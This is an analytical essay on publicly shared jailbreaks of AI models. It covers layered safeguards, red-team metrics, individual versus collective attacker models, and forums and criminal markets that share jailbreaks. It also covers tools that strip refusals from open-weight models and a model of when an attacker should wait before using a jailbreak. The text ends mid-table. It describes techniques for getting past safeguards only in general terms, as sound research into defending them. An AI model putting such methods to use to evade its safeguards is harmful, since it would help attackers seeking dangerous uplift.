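# Publicly shared AI jailbreaks and the case for modeling attackers as a group

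## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the attacker that tests assume

People who find ways past an AI model's safeguards often post them, and anyone who reads such a post can try the same method. Developers and outside testers therefore have to decide whether to judge a safeguard by what one malicious person can do alone, or by what that person can do with everything others have posted. A safeguard may stop nearly everyone who attacks it alone and still fail widely once one of them publishes a method that works.

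Most of the models concerned are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer requests written in ordinary language. Knowledge that helps a chemistry student or a security engineer can also help someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a network. A safeguard is any measure a developer takes against such misuse of a model that people can already use. How much a safeguard matters depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools he already has. If a search engine gives him the same answer, blocking it in the model achieves little.

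### What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. The attacker uses the same text box as every other user and changes only what he writes in it. A well-trained model declines an outright request for help with a crime, but it sometimes answers if he presents the request as a scene in a story or writes it in an unusual encoding.

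*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, separates the hazard, the kind of harm that may result, from the attack, the mechanism that gets the model to comply. Because the same attack can be used for many hazards, someone who reads a posted jailbreak can substitute their own request, even if their purpose differs from the finder's.

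A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons or hacking, though organisations define the term differently. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few specific behaviors. The difference matters because serious harm usually takes more than one answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, consulted biosecurity experts before it released a model under stricter protections. It reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that AI would contribute to the risk of biological weapons mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated conversations. A person in the middle of such a process needs a method that keeps working as their questions change, so Anthropic aimed its protections at universal jailbreaks rather than at the extraction of single facts that are already easy to find.

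### The layers around a hosted model

Most people use a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls. Users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can place several safeguards along the way.

Refusal training is the innermost safeguard. The developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests, for example by teaching it to follow a written set of principles. This training shapes how the model tends to respond, so the model can still comply with such a request if the prompt is unlike anything the training covered.

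A classifier is an AI system, separate from the model, that reads inputs and outputs and blocks harmful ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses an input classifier to check each request and reject harmful ones before the model sees them. An output classifier then examines the request and the answer together, which helps when a question looks innocent but the answer does not. To build classifiers of this kind, Anthropic first sorted uses of its models into prohibited uses, permissible uses that are close to dangerous ones, and clearly permissible uses. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to tell them apart.

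No classifier is perfect, so developers must trade off blocking harmless requests against letting dangerous ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its Claude models, describes a "safety margin" in which the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. As a result, ordinary users have some harmless requests refused. An attacker who gets past the classifier may also have reached only harmless requests that the margin had blocked, and Anthropic counts such a jailbreak as minor.

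Other safeguards act after the conversation. Monitoring software can be slower and more accurate than a live classifier because no user is waiting while it checks logged conversations, but it finds a harmful answer only after the user has it. Developers can still act on what it finds. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe suspends a user who keeps making suspicious requests, then warns him, then bans him, and in the worst cases reports him to the authorities. A ban does little if the user can open a new account within a minute, so they add identity checks like those banks use. Identity checks also make exceptions possible. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some classifier blocks so that legitimate scientists can work.

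The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models and their safeguards, sorts all these measures by function in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop a person who already has access from getting harmful behavior out of the model, and access safeguards keep attackers from reaching the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. They include watching public forums for new jailbreaks and running a bug bounty, which pays people who report a weakness to the developer.

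Developers call this layering defense in depth. Each layer has holes, and developers hope that another layer will stop a prompt that gets through one. A prompt that talks the model out of refusing may still produce an answer that the output classifier recognises. Layers also make it risky to search for a jailbreak, because trial and error produces blocked requests that can get the attacker banned. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak avoids most of those blocked requests, at least if it works as posted.

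### Models that the developer cannot recall

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, anyone can download, change and run. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer has no account for the developer to ban and leaves no log for the developer to read. Any classifier that came with the model runs only if the attacker chooses to run it. The attacker can also train the model further until it stops refusing, which removes the innermost safeguard.

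When somebody posts a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can retrain its classifiers or the model itself, and the repair reaches every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but the old files stay on every machine that holds them. The think tank CFG writes in *Beyond the binary* that such models "cannot be contained" once released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there are fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed model documentation and found a general absence of reporting on resistance to tampering.

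Shared jailbreaks therefore matter mainly for hosted models. With open-weight models, people may instead share an altered model that no longer refuses, and anyone who downloads it doesn't need a jailbreak. A company can also host an open-weight model and protect that service with classifiers, but an attacker can run the same model on their own hardware without the classifiers.

### What a red-team test measures

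Developers and outside institutes test safeguards using red-teamers, people who have permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Software now does part of this work.

The simplest result is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak obtains a harmful answer. Taken alone it can mislead, because a model that often answers harmful requests anyway will show a high rate under any attack. Maple and colleagues correct for this by putting each request to the model twice, once plainly and once inside a jailbreak. They then subtract:

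resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

If a model responds safely to 90 of 100 plain requests and to 70 of the same 100 under attack, the gap is 20 points. The attack accounts for that gap but not for the 10 failures on plain requests. A small gap is not always good, since a model that refuses everything would have a gap of zero.

The rate also depends on what the testers count as success. A model can answer a request without giving anything useful. Some jailbreaks impair the model's reasoning as well as its caution, and Anthropic argues that jailbreaks are unlikely to help an attacker if they make the model much less capable. Clymer and colleagues grade each response by how much it helps, from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the model would give with its safeguards switched off.

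Even a careful success rate leaves out how hard the jailbreak was to find. Other tests therefore measure effort, in money or in hours. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by automated search. Clymer and colleagues record, for each red-teamer, how many harmful requests he has got answered after a given time. From these records they estimate *E*(*r*), the total time that an attacker must spend on evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered. If he makes *Q* requests a day, an unprotected model would serve him in *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards he reaches the same point after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, and they assume that his chance of causing harm is then the same as it would have been earlier without them:

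*p*<sub>with safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>without safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

On this view, safeguards protect people by using up the attacker's time. Someone who needs thirty answers and gets three a day would finish in ten days. If safeguards add another sixty days, he may give up. Clymer and colleagues call this deliberately simple model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but it shows why hours of effort are worth measuring and why it matters if someone else has already put in those hours.

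### The attacker behind the result

Every such number depends on the attacker the testers assume. They cannot try every prompt, so they decide, openly or not, how skilled and persistent the attacker is and what he can see. Maple and colleagues assume someone who sends one prompt, sees one response and cannot adjust his approach, although his techniques come from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Timm and colleagues also start from publicly available techniques, which they combine at random or with an expert's guidance, but they leave out methods that keep adapting to the model under attack. A model that passes either test might still fail against a more patient attacker.

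Clymer and colleagues try to err on the side of overestimating the attacker. They want to bound the danger from a novice, whom they define as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They have their developer hire red-teamers who are better than a novice at evading safeguards and who own no shares in the company, and pay them for success. The red-teamers may submit any input and use any resource available to a novice, including social media and black markets for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues reason that if these red-teamers fail, novices will too.

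Researchers disagree about how strong the assumed attacker should be. The workshop abstract *How (not) to hack AI?* argues that too much of the literature focuses on worst-case adversaries with advanced optimisation methods, with little thought about whether the jailbreaks they discover matter for safety. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), whose writers include several Scale AI researchers, calls for tests that reflect what real attackers might do. These are fair demands, but the public sharing of jailbreaks complicates them. A realistic attacker may have no skill and still hold a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find, so testers cannot judge the strength of the method by the attacker's skill.

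A safeguard test can be based on one of two attacker models. Under the individual attacker model, each attacker has only the jailbreaks he could find himself. Under the collective attacker model, an attacker may have the best jailbreak that anyone has found and shared. By analogy, if each visitor to an office building has to guess the door code alone, the door is as secure as the code is hard to guess. If one visitor works out the code and writes it on the wall, anyone who reads it can get in until the owner changes it.

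In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the individual model sets *E*(*r*) to the time one person needs to search for a jailbreak, while the collective model sets it to the time that person needs to come across a post and get it to work, which can be far shorter. Clymer and colleagues take this possibility seriously because a much larger group of people can look for jailbreaks after release, and although most of them may mean no harm, novices with worse intentions could use the jailbreaks that group shares. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) includes a simple simulation based on similar assumptions, in which novice users take any jailbreak that works and are more likely to come across popular ones, while experienced users keep up with the latest jailbreaks.

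Under the collective model, individual attackers can still fail. Anthropic's draft scheme for rating the severity of jailbreaks has separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how much effort and skill he needs to turn it into a working attack. Posting a technique publicly makes it easy to obtain, but using it may still take many retries and considerable practice with language models, in which case the attacker's own ability matters. Testing a model before release is also difficult because nobody has yet posted jailbreaks made for it. Testers can collect older methods, but they have to guess what a far larger number of people will find once they have access.

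## Why one person's discovery can serve many attackers

The collective attacker model assumes that once one person finds a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. That depends on what a jailbreak is and on who faces the same safeguards.

A jailbreak is text, or a short program that turns a request into the text to send. It is easy to copy, and the person who found it can still use it after sharing it. A thousand people can paste the same text into the same chatbot on the same afternoon.

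Heavy use may still shorten the time a jailbreak works. Monitoring software has more chances to detect a popular method, so a jailbreak that its finder tries twice a month could last longer than one that ten thousand people try in a weekend. This effect may be weak, though. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it had given less priority to checking conversations after the fact because it had not found the results actionable enough. A developer in that position learns of a jailbreak mainly from reports or forum posts.

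The argument also holds only if attackers face the same safeguard. Users of a hosted model mostly do, so a prompt that works from one account will probably work from another. Anthropic sends the same test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds that also offer its models, to check that all three block the same content. This consistency stops attackers from picking the weakest platform, but it also means that a jailbreak found on one platform will probably work on the others.

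The remaining premise is that finding a jailbreak takes more skill than using one. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher whose team has spent two years working with most of the leading developers to attack safeguards compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently gives harmful and accurate information. People can follow a recipe they could not have invented. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use" when the company first committed to stronger protections. That was true of models that relied on refusal training. Classifiers may narrow the gap between the skill needed to find a jailbreak and the skill needed to use one, since even skilled people in one Anthropic challenge had to keep adjusting their method from question to question.

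### The same problem in software

Computer security has long had this problem. Finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it both take skill, but anyone can run the finished code without understanding the flaw. Security professionals disparagingly call people who do this "script kiddies". Copy protection fails in a similar way. Once one person strips the protection from a film or game and shares the copy, the people who download it don't have to break the protection themselves.

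A posted jailbreak is closer to the exploit code, because each user still has to get it past a working safeguard. The clean copy is more like an open-weight model that somebody has trained to stop refusing.

Developers of AI models have borrowed some remedies from software. Anthropic describes its bug bounty as following best practices for securing high-value software, and hopes it will draw in jailbreaks that people would otherwise sell, share or keep to themselves. Developers can repair a hosted model without waiting for users to install anything, whereas a software company's customers may take months to install a patch, and the exploit keeps working on their machines until they do. But jailbreaks can be harder to fix, because a programmer can often correct the exact line of code that caused a software flaw, while a classifier learns from examples and may miss a reworded version of a jailbreak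 it has learned to block.

### The chance that somebody finds one

Suppose that *N* people attack a safeguard and that each has the same chance *p* of finding a jailbreak, whatever the others do. One person fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

*P*(found) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Suppose one person working alone has a 1% chance, *p*, of finding a jailbreak. The chance that at least one person finds one is 50% with 69 people, 63% with 100, and 99% with 500. A tester who hires one attacker would see the safeguard hold 99 times out of 100. That fairly measures what one attacker can do, but a developer who expected the safeguard to hold against 500 attackers would almost certainly be wrong.

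When *p* is small, the chance that somebody finds a jailbreak depends almost entirely on *Np*, the average number of people who find one. If a developer makes its safeguard ten times harder to beat, *p* falls to 0.1%. But if the model also becomes so popular that 5,000 people attack it instead of 500, the chance is 99% again.

### From the finder to an unskilled user

A discovery does not help an unskilled attacker unless several other things happen. The finder has to post it, the post has to reach the attacker before the developer repairs the safeguard, and the jailbreak has to work when he tries it. If each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, his chance is the product:

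*P*(success) = *P*(found) × *P*(posted) × *P*(reaches him before repair) × *P*(works in his hands)

With invented values of 0.99, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for the factors, this person's chance of succeeding with a shared jailbreak is about 5%. If his chance of succeeding by finding one himself is one in a thousand, sharing makes him about fifty times as likely to succeed. Later sections examine the evidence on each factor.

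The chain also gives a rough idea of which efforts help a developer most. With 500 people searching, halving *p* to 0.5% lowers the chance of discovery only from 99% to 92%, and the attacker's chance from about 5% to 4.6%. Halving the chance that a jailbreak reaches the attacker before the repair cuts his chance to 2.5%. Once discovery is nearly certain, a developer gains more from repairing jailbreaks quickly, or from persuading finders to report them, than from modestly improving the safeguard.

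That conclusion depends on treating posting as a single event. With 500 people and a *p* of 1%, about five people find a jailbreak, and each decides separately whether to post it. If each posts with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)<sup>500</sup>, or 63%, and the unskilled attacker's chance rises from 5% to about 16%. A safeguard that is harder to break then helps more, because fewer people have a jailbreak to post. Halving *p* lowers the attacker's chance from 16% to about 10%.

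Sharing also makes attackers more likely to succeed or fail together. If 100 unskilled attackers each work alone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, there is roughly a 10% chance that any of them succeeds, and usually only one does. If they all depend on the same post instead, then under the invented values above, nobody posts a working jailbreak about four times in five, and all 100 fail. The other fifth of the time, about 25 succeed at around the same time, assuming that whether the post reaches and works for one attacker doesn't affect the others. A long period without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety under the collective model than under the individual one.

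### Attackers who copy each other, and attackers who are better

Real attackers do not search independently. They read the same posts and try the same ideas, so 500 people may amount to far fewer separate attempts. If they worked in groups of ten and everyone in a group tried the same things, there would be 50 separate attempts, and the chance of a discovery at a *p* of 1% would fall from 99% to 39%. Anthropic reported some evidence of such overlap in February 2026, observing that many of the jailbreaks its red-teaming found exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one may also close others that nobody has found.

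The formula can also mislead because *p* is unknown. Suppose a developer thinks its new classifier is equally likely to have a weakness that each person has a 2% chance of finding, or to have no such weakness. The average *p* is still 1%, but the chance that 500 people find a jailbreak is now about 50%, because they will almost certainly find the weakness if it exists, and extra people make no difference if it doesn't. Putting an average *p* into the formula overstates the chance of a jailbreak when the uncertainty is about the safeguard itself. The formula can also understate that chance when people cooperate, since someone who posts half a method may let a stranger finish it.

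Differences in skill raise the chance of a discovery. Suppose 490 of the 500 people each have a 0.1% chance of finding a jailbreak and the other ten each have a 20% chance. The chance that at least one person finds one is 93%. It falls to 39% without the ten experts, but only to 89% without the other 490. A developer who wants to know what the public will find should worry more about whether its testers included people as good as those ten than about how many testers it had.

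Skill does seem to be this uneven. Anthropic reported that of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question of its challenge, only four managed all eight. Organisations also differ. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed reading of the company's August 2026 risk report, the AI commentator thezvi (2026) concluded that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels are. He doubted that even the institute comes near the limit of what is possible. He also quotes Anthropic as wanting its internal red-teamers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the "collective abilities" of its bug bounty participants. Anthropic is thus comparing its testers with a group of attackers, as the collective model would suggest, though the bounty participants may not be the most skilled attackers at large.

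### How Anthropic ranks the routes to misuse

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report centers its threat model on attackers as a group. The policy behind the report requires protections robust to persistent misuse, which Anthropic interpreted as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm rather than stopping every conceivable one. It judged the most likely path to be someone using a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to get sustained help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

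Anthropic calls a jailbreak publicly known if people can readily find it by searching the internet for words like "jailbreak", and highly effective if it leaves the model able to give detailed, accurate help. The company has in mind attackers with only basic scientific or technical training. It gave special attention to their use of such jailbreaks because many were already widely known for models without the new classifiers.

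Anthropic's reasons for expecting the classifiers to help follow the chain above fairly closely. It expected jailbreaks to be hard to find, and expected fewer people to look for them because the classifiers cover a small set of topics and scientists with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. It also expected to notice most jailbreaks through its bounty and by watching forums, and to fix them quickly. Those that remained would probably make the model's answers worse. From these points Anthropic predicted, by judgment rather than measurement, that such jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less".

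The company considered six other routes and thought all of them less likely. The table gives its reasons from May 2025 and shows how its February 2026 report treated each route.

| Route | Why the company thought it unlikely in 2025 | View in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker finds a universal jailbreak himself | He would have to find it well before bounty hunters, red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks | Plausible, but extensive red-teaming finds few, and most seem to impair the model |
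| He gets a private one from someone else, for example on a black market | The seller would have to keep it from anyone who might report it, and buying it risks detection | Much the same |
| He abuses an exemption meant for trusted users, or steals such a user's access | The company vets and monitors these users and watches for leaked access keys | Unlikely, "though not implausible", with more exemptions to come |
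| He steals the model's weights | Security controls make this very hard for the vast majority of attackers | Very hard for the majority of attackers |
| Someone else steals the weights and spreads an unguarded copy | The theft is hard, and the company would probably learn of the copy and act against it | Much the same |
| He asks innocent-looking questions whose answers add up | The company designed the classifiers to block this | Much the same |

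The 2025 argument against the first two routes also depends on many people searching for jailbreaks. A lone attacker is unlikely to be the first to find a given jailbreak if hundreds of capable people are looking for it, and once one of them reports or posts it, the developer can respond. So having many searchers makes a public jailbreak likely and a lasting private one less likely. But if most finders keep quiet, a private jailbreak can survive even though many people know it. By February 2026, Anthropic no longer relied on this argument when it discussed the attacker who works alone, and instead cited how few universal jailbreaks its testers find and how much those overlap.

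Anthropic otherwise kept its ranking in February 2026, though it had narrowed the analysis to chemical and biological weapons because knowledge speeds up work on those far more than on nuclear ones. It knew of no public universal jailbreak of its improved classifiers since their launch in May 2025. Contractors who searched private online spaces had found none either, but the company admitted that it could not tell whether none existed or the contractors had failed to get into the right places. Bounty participants and outside red-teamers did find jailbreaks in that period, some of which took longer to fix than the company had hoped, but as far as Anthropic could see, people were not posting them.

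The August 2026 report seems to have kept the same outlook. thezvi wrote that its discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier reports, and he again objected to the company's focus on universal jailbreaks. The report also described a lapse that gave contractors access to models without bioweapon filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the lapse lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. thezvi writes that a label had marked an outside vendor's traffic as internal use, and that roughly 50,000 people were involved.

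None of them needed a jailbreak. In February, while this was going on, Anthropic had counted only a few hundred exempt users apart from one large life sciences company and its government service. thezvi also describes a small number of contractors who obtained a key to unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. There is no sign in either account that anyone sought a weapon, but 50,000 people is a lot for a route the company had called unlikely. In 2025 Anthropic had written that any period when its output classifiers failed and let harmful answers through would be somewhat like one with a public universal jailbreak, but worse, and that it expected such periods to be rare.

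### How long the attacker needs help

The ranking depends on the company's view that an attacker needs the model's help throughout a long project. In 2025 Anthropic assumed that the project would take weeks to months and that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers. The February 2026 report gives the length as on the order of months. On that assumption, the company can accept that a public jailbreak may sometimes be available for a while.

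An example with invented numbers shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose an attacker needs 36 answers and has to spend two days trying out each one before he knows what to ask next. With no safeguards, he finishes in 72 days. Now suppose a public jailbreak works on one day in every ten. He gets only one answer each time, so the project takes almost a year. In the notation of Clymer and colleagues, safeguards have added about nine months, and he may well give up. But if he could write down all 36 questions in advance, he could ask them on the first day the jailbreak worked, and safeguards would delay him by nine days at most.

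Anthropic acknowledged the second possibility, that a novice might quickly get a detailed plan from the model and then carry it out over months without further help. The company said it could not confidently judge how likely this was, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It argued that anyone with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice, and that its classifiers also block short requests. In February 2026 Anthropic repeated the point and added that its confidence in the safeguards is lower if short interactions are enough.

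thezvi agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous but thinks a single exchange could matter a good deal. In his view such projects often stall at particular bottlenecks, and an attacker may have only one, or a small fixed number, that he cannot get past alone. One good answer might be enough for him. The disagreement is partly about biology, and no red-team exercise can settle it. It does affect how reassuring Anthropic's forecast is. If working jailbreaks appeared at regular intervals, on one day in every five or ten, an attacker who needed a single session would have to wait less than two weeks.

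## Where jailbreaks are posted and why some are kept private

An unskilled attacker can use a jailbreak only if whoever found it shares it and it reaches the attacker before the developer fixes the safeguard. Both depend on where and in what form people share jailbreaks, and on how many finders keep theirs private.

### From a general idea to a modified model

The least complete form of a jailbreak that a person can share is the idea behind it. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2026, researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing their requests as poetry. A reader learns that the approach has worked but still has to write the verse, try it on a model and adjust it when the model refuses.

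A recipe sets out the steps of a jailbreak in order. An exact prompt is already written except for a space where the user puts his request. A tool fills in that space and sends the prompt to the model, so the user may never see the jailbreak. Somebody makes a modified model by removing the refusals from a copy of an open-weight model, and the user can then just ask his question.

Jailbreaks shared in a more finished form save the user work, but some also help the developer. A developer who finds an exact prompt can train a classifier on it right away. An idea can lead to hundreds of different prompts, and blocking one may leave the rest working. Modified models don't give the developer this advantage, because the developer cannot recall them.

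### What people posted in 2023

The most detailed record of public sharing is JailbreakHub, a collection that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Do Anything Now*. It contains 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, the first year of ChatGPT. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts, and two open datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks, relying mainly on labels from each platform's users. As a check, three people each judged a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly.

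Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared only one. Shen and colleagues infer that most posters were amateurs whose prompts might not work reliably, and they found that comments under such posts often discussed whether the prompt worked. Twenty-eight accounts refined their jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The busiest, a Discord account, posted 36 on three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4. This unevenness resembles the earlier example in which ten experts mattered more than 490 other people, although JailbreakHub measures persistence, which is only loosely related to skill.

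Shen and colleagues also grouped jailbreaks with similar text. They found 131 groups, which they call communities, though each is a family of related prompts that may come from many forums. About nine in ten of these families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families on two platforms or servers, and it circulated for 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven platforms or servers, and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak spreads because it works. That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from early luck, since more people write variations of a prompt when more people see it.

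Until August 2023, 62% to 100% of each month's jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% came from websites. Shen and colleagues single out FlowGPT, where anyone could upload and search for prompts. Some FlowGPT users had begun to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a ready-made service, and people used forums more to advertise these services. For a novice, using one was easier than copying a prompt from a discussion and hoping it still worked.

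Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family that started on Discord took 142 days to reach Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites, because the people who shared it had asked others not to repost it in public, where the developer might notice. A jailbreak can therefore be widely known within a group while the developer knows nothing about it. Someone watching only Reddit would have learned of this one almost five months after it first appeared.

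JailbreakHub probably misses much of this half-private sharing, because Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory and studied only the ones with the most members. Their findings are also partly historical, since nine in ten of the FlowGPT jailbreaks targeted GPT-3.5. Developers then relied mostly on refusal training, and one person's prompt could work for weeks on a very large number of accounts.

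### Forums since 2025

More recent measurements are smaller and harder to compare. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) used software to collect posts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X between January and May 2025, and identified 198 jailbreaks and similar attacks. The software first found 42.9% of them on Discord. The collection did not cover prompt-sharing websites like the ones that led in late 2023, so it cannot show whether people went back to Discord or never left. It also covered only public Discord servers, and Discord's share would be higher if private ones could be counted.

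Reddit shut down r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the best-known public forum, on December 18, 2025, when it had over 229,000 users (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Shen and colleagues had recorded 13,500 users two years earlier. PiunikaWeb also reported that X was changing its rules the same day to make jailbreaking a punishable offense.

Closing a forum removes a place that novices could find with one search, but the developer can no longer read what people were trying there, and members may move to groups that are harder to monitor. Anthropic has already had this difficulty with the private online spaces that its contractors searched.

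Some large groups remain. An anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator runs a Discord community of more than 20,000 members who develop new methods together, according to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). The new rules on X may also be weak. Six months after X announced them, Pliny claimed on the site that he had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with the company's newest classifiers, and described his method in general terms.

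### Paid tools on criminal forums

Criminals share jailbreaks too, and some of them charge for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes research by Cato CTRL, part of the security company Cato Networks, on a person who uses the name Trim. On March 31, 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six methods for getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus. Another user confirmed in a detailed reply that they worked. By June 21, Trim had returned to the forum with a product that had the Claude jailbreaks built in, scanned websites for weaknesses, and reported the results. He offered free access to the first 50 testers.

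The recipe became a tool in less than three months. Trim said he had paid a reseller $4 for a key to Claude. Buying keys this way weakens the account checks that are meant to make bans effective. An advertisement is poor evidence that a product works or that anyone bought it, and Cato Networks sells protection against such threats.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is a much broader study and gives less cause for alarm. It drew on a collection of more than 100 million messages from criminal forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years, and found considerable interest in AI but much less use of it. People selling jailbroken models as "Dark AI" often present them as hacking instructors, a role that Hughes and colleagues think others overstate too. Newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and unskilled criminals got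 more from ready-made scripts than from asking a chatbot to write code. Most criminals who did use AI used ordinary commercial products. The study also found encouraging signs that safeguards had an effect.

The two accounts can both be right, since one seller is weak evidence of what most criminals do. Hughes and colleagues published their study in the month Trim first posted, too early to cover his product. Their result may also be specific to hacking, where an unskilled person has plenty of ready-made scripts to choose from. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has no comparable stock of finished tools, so a jailbroken model could help them more.

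Some jailbreaks are shared privately, where people watching public forums would not see them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. If the reports are accurate, an attacker can get a jailbreak from an instructor, who can also show him how to use it.

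### Models that no longer refuse

For open-weight models, people share the altered model itself. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of a Financial Times article from May 2026, describes a free tool called Heretic that removes a model's refusals. The Financial Times used it on Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without special hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 also answered a question about dispersing a toxic gas indoors.

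Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that others had downloaded these models 13 million times. That would average about 3,700 downloads per model. Both figures are his own, and one person or automated system can download the same model many times, so they don't show how many people use such models or what for. But they suggest that many users now download a model someone else has already altered instead of using the tool themselves. Weidmann also said he had removed the refusals from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

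Google called the removal of refusals a known technical challenge for all open models and said it tests its models thoroughly before release. GitHub, which hosts Heretic, said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to build malware, because it has educational value and helps security researchers. Under that policy, Heretic is likely to stay online. Removing it would have little effect on the thousands of altered models that people have already copied.

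Criminals have noticed these models too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (August 2025) searched three underground forums and found 16,106 listings that matched the names of known uncensored models, of which only 32 were relevant after filtering and a manual check. These 32 listings referred to 61 models. Twenty advertised applications built on such models. In the others, skilled users explained how to set up a model on one's own computer, for people who did not want to pay for a criminal service. The count is small, but a search by model name would miss sellers who rename a model without saying what it is based on.

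An attacker who uses a modified open model doesn't have to worry about the developer patching it, but gives up some capability. According to The Irish Times, open models have historically caught up with the leading closed ones within six to twelve months. If that holds, safeguards on a hosted model mainly restrict access to capabilities that the best open models don't yet have, and a posted jailbreak for the hosted model is most valuable before open models catch up.

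### When an attacker does better to wait

The Spokesman-Review reports that some people who find a jailbreak keep it secret so they can use it before AI companies fix it. The Discord users who asked for silence were also worried about a fix. This worry suggests that a criminal with a good jailbreak should use it soon, before the developer finds it by other means. A July 2026 post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, presents a simple model in which the criminal may do better to wait.

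Its author considers an attacker who has one strong jailbreak and chooses when to use it. Waiting is risky because the developer may improve its classifiers, somebody else may report the same jailbreak, or the method may fail on later models. But later models will also be more capable, so a jailbreak that still works will be worth more. If the jailbreak has an even chance of still working after *h* months (its half-life), the chance that it works after a delay of *D* months is 2<sup>−*D*/*h*</sup>.

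Let *t* be the number of months in which model capability doubles. The author assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value. A jailbreak that would earn a criminal $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Measured against using the jailbreak today, the expected value of waiting is

*U*(*D*) = 2<sup>−*D*/*h*</sup> × (1 + *D*/*t*)

The best delay follows from comparing two rates. The chance that the jailbreak works falls by a constant proportion, ln 2/*h* per month. The value of a working jailbreak rises at a proportional rate of 1/(*t* + *D*) per month, which is fastest at the start and slows as the delay grows. The attacker should wait as long as the second rate is higher than the first. They are equal when *t* + *D* = *h*/ln 2, so the best delay is

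*D*\* = *h*/ln 2 − *t*

or zero if that is negative. For *t* the author uses 4.3 months, the rate at which the research organisation METR finds that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling. With that value the attacker gains by waiting only if the half-life is more than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, if using it today is worth 1 |
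|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about a day | 99% | 1.0 |
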